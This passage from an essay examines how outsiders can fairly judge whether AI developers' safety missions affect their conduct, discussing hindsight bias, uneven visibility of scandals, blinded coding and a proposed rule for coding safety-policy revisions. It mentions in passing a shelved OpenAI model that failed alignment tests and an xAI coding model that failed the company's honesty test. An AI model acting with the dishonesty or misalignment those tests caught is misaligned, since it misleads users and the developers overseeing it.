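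That caution is reasonable even if every witness is honest. In a study that Fischhoff describes, students estimated the chances of events on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave to events they believed had happened. Yudkowsky probably did make the prediction, but nobody can now recover how confident he was or exactly what would have counted as a failure.

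He also asked people to "tally only how things *end up*" and to ignore promises and hopeful signs along the way. Ignoring promises that are easy to make is sensible. But without an end date, the tally can only move against the company, because a broken promise counts immediately and a kept one never counts, since it could still be broken later.

### Unequal visibility

A count of bad episodes depends on how many happened and on how many became public:

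reported episodes = actual episodes × chance that outsiders learn of each one

Suppose one firm has 10 serious safety lapses and outsiders learn of 60 percent of them, while another has 20 and outsiders learn of 10 percent. The public will know of six at the first firm and two at the second, so the firm with half as many lapses will look three times as bad. Correcting for exposure doesn't solve this, because the missing lapses happened but outsiders didn't learn of them.

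The conduct of some developers is probably much more visible than that of others. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed testimony and private messages about its leaders, and nobody has obtained comparable material about the leaders of DeepSeek or Mistral. Departing staff widen this gap, because researchers who joined a company for its safety mission have a reason to protest publicly when it disappoints them, as Jan Leike did. A company that never attracted such people will have fewer public resignations over safety. A safety mission can therefore increase the number of known scandals without making conduct any worse.

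Good behavior is also unequally visible, since companies announce it themselves. A developer that markets itself on safety has a strong reason to tell customers why it delayed a model, while one that markets its speed may prefer to say nothing. The distortions in reports of good and bad behavior may not cancel out, so subtracting the bad episodes from the good ones doesn't solve the problem. It's better to count a kind of event that outsiders can see equally well at every firm that could have one, such as a change to a published policy.

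### The case for learning from one event

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz were more hopeful about learning from single events in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). Organizations often have to learn from rare events, such as a plane crash or a military disaster. They can learn more from each one by studying many aspects of it and by having people with different jobs and aims interpret it. They can also study near misses and work through what might easily have happened instead, because close study of one event can reveal something about the other ways it could have gone.

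By this reasoning, the model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026 deserves as much attention as a scandal. But March and his colleagues saw that near misses are ambiguous. A pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that pilots can cope with the danger. Likewise, OpenAI trained a model that failed its alignment tests, but it used those tests to find the problem before release.

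March and his colleagues' argument works best for an organization that studies its own experience and has access to its own records and staff. Outsiders have only what courts, journalists and former employees reveal. The researchers also warned that members of an organization can come to share a wrong interpretation. Communities that follow AI companies closely face the same risk, since people who repeat one story to each other can mistake their agreement for confirmation.

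What people can learn from a single event depends on their purpose. The founders of a new safety-branded developer can conclude from the OpenAI crisis that a board should gather written evidence and prepare the staff before removing a chief executive. That lesson is valuable even if such a crisis happens only once in 50 years, but a verdict on missions in general requires knowing how often such events happen.

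### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Memories of old predictions drift toward what happened, so the remedy is to write predictions down. There is some evidence from medicine that committing to a test in advance changes the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart and lung trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed around that time, so registration may not explain all of this very large drop.

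Written predictions have to be specific. In April 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Few commentators commit to even this much. Seven months later Anthropic announced its six-week delay, and his wording doesn't settle whether that was "extended" or "importantly costly". "At least three months, while a rival releases a stronger model" would have been easier to judge.

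Hiding the firms' names from coders addresses halo effects more directly. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, as measured by the odds ratio, by 36 percent on average. An AI firm's identity is harder to hide than a patient's treatment, because anyone who reads that a board fired its chief executive and took him back within five days will recognize OpenAI. Coders can work from short extracts without product names and then guess the firm, so that readers can see how often hiding the name failed.

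Source monitoring may also help when raters have to rely on memory. Raters check whether they recall a behavior itself or only have a feeling that it fits. In *Using a Source Monitoring Technique to Reduce the Effects of Performance Expectations*, Evans gave raters information about how well the people they were rating had performed. Raters who did not use source monitoring "remembered" more effective behavior in supposedly good performers, while those who used it did not show this bias. Interviewers could ask former employees of AI companies to make the same distinction.

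A register of all comparable events protects against counting only the memorable ones. Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant studies that companies had registered with American drug regulators. The regulators judged about half of them positive, but 94 percent of those published in journals appeared positive. Most of the studies that regulators did not judge positive were either never published or published in a form that made them look successful. Famous episodes give a similarly skewed sample of how AI companies behave.

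Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a simpler safeguard in 1984. Students with strong views on the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder, and rated the studies that supported their own side as better research. Asking them to consider whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias, while asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help.

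Bayes' rule gives this question an exact form. Before the evidence arrives, the average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her present belief:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

In the earlier example, coding version 3.0 as a broken promise lowered someone's belief in a mission effect from 50 to 29 percent. By the same numbers, her belief would have risen to 62 percent if Anthropic had kept the promise. If she would have dismissed a kept promise as public relations, she has no grounds for lowering her belief over a broken one. Critics can check themselves this way, and so can defenders who treat every revision as a sign of honesty.

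Opponents can also design a test together. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Kahneman had published conflicting results on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. With Barbara Mellers as mediator, they reanalyzed the data and agreed in 2023 that happiness levels off only for the least happy fifth of people. Such collaborations don't always end in agreement. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI and skeptics spent weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Disputes over AI companies' conduct fall somewhere between a dispute about existing data and one about the distant future, so collaboration is worth trying on events that will happen within a year or two.

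### A coding rule for the next policy revision

A supporter and a skeptic of the mission effect could agree now on how to code the changes firms make to their safety frameworks in 2027. They would cover every firm on the July 2026 index and compare each framework with an archived copy every month, so that they didn't depend on leaks to find changes. California's Senate Bill 53 helps because it requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. For each revision, the coders would answer five questions.

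| Question | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Does the new text permit anything that the old text ruled out? | Looser, not looser, unclear |
| Does the new text rule out anything that the old text permitted? | Tighter, not tighter, unclear |
| Could a loosened duty have delayed a training run or a release? | Costly, not costly |
| Did the firm mention the loosening in its announcement or changelog? | Announced, unannounced |
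| In the previous 90 days, had the firm said that a model was near the relevant threshold? | Close, not close |

The event to count is a costly loosening, which is any revision labeled both "looser" and "costly". Changing "we will" to "we may consider" counts as looser. So does redefining a threshold so that fewer models reach it, or making a duty depend on what rivals do. New disclosure duties go in the second row and don't cancel a loosening. A firm with no costly duties gets the entry "nothing to weaken", so that its lack of loosenings doesn't count in its favor.

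Someone who takes no part in the coding would prepare the extracts and remove the names. Two coders would then work separately and publish their rate of agreement before discussing any differences. The rule leaves out words such as "betrayal" and "candor" because coders would disagree about them for reasons that have little to do with the text.

Both sides would also write down their probabilities before January. Suppose they agree that a safety-branded developer has a 30 percent chance of a costly loosening during the year if missions have an effect, and a 50 percent chance if they don't. A loosening would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which would lower a reader's probability that missions have an effect from 50 percent to 38 percent. A year without one would have a ratio of 1.4 and raise that probability from 50 percent to 58 percent. These figures are invented, but with similar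 ones, one year's result could not justify a complete change of mind in either direction.

Testing the rule on old cases is a useful check. The broad escape clause that Anthropic put in a footnote in October 2024 and the February 2026 revision would both count as costly loosenings. The footnote would be "unannounced" if the changelog also omitted it, yet the later revision caused almost all the anger. These cases can't count as evidence under the rule, though, because anyone who writes it today already knows about them.

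The rule also covers only what companies promise. xAI left its framework unchanged when it released a coding model that failed the company's own honesty test, so breaches would need a separate list. That list would be less reliable, because outsiders can compare two documents much more easily than they can find out whether a company is following one.
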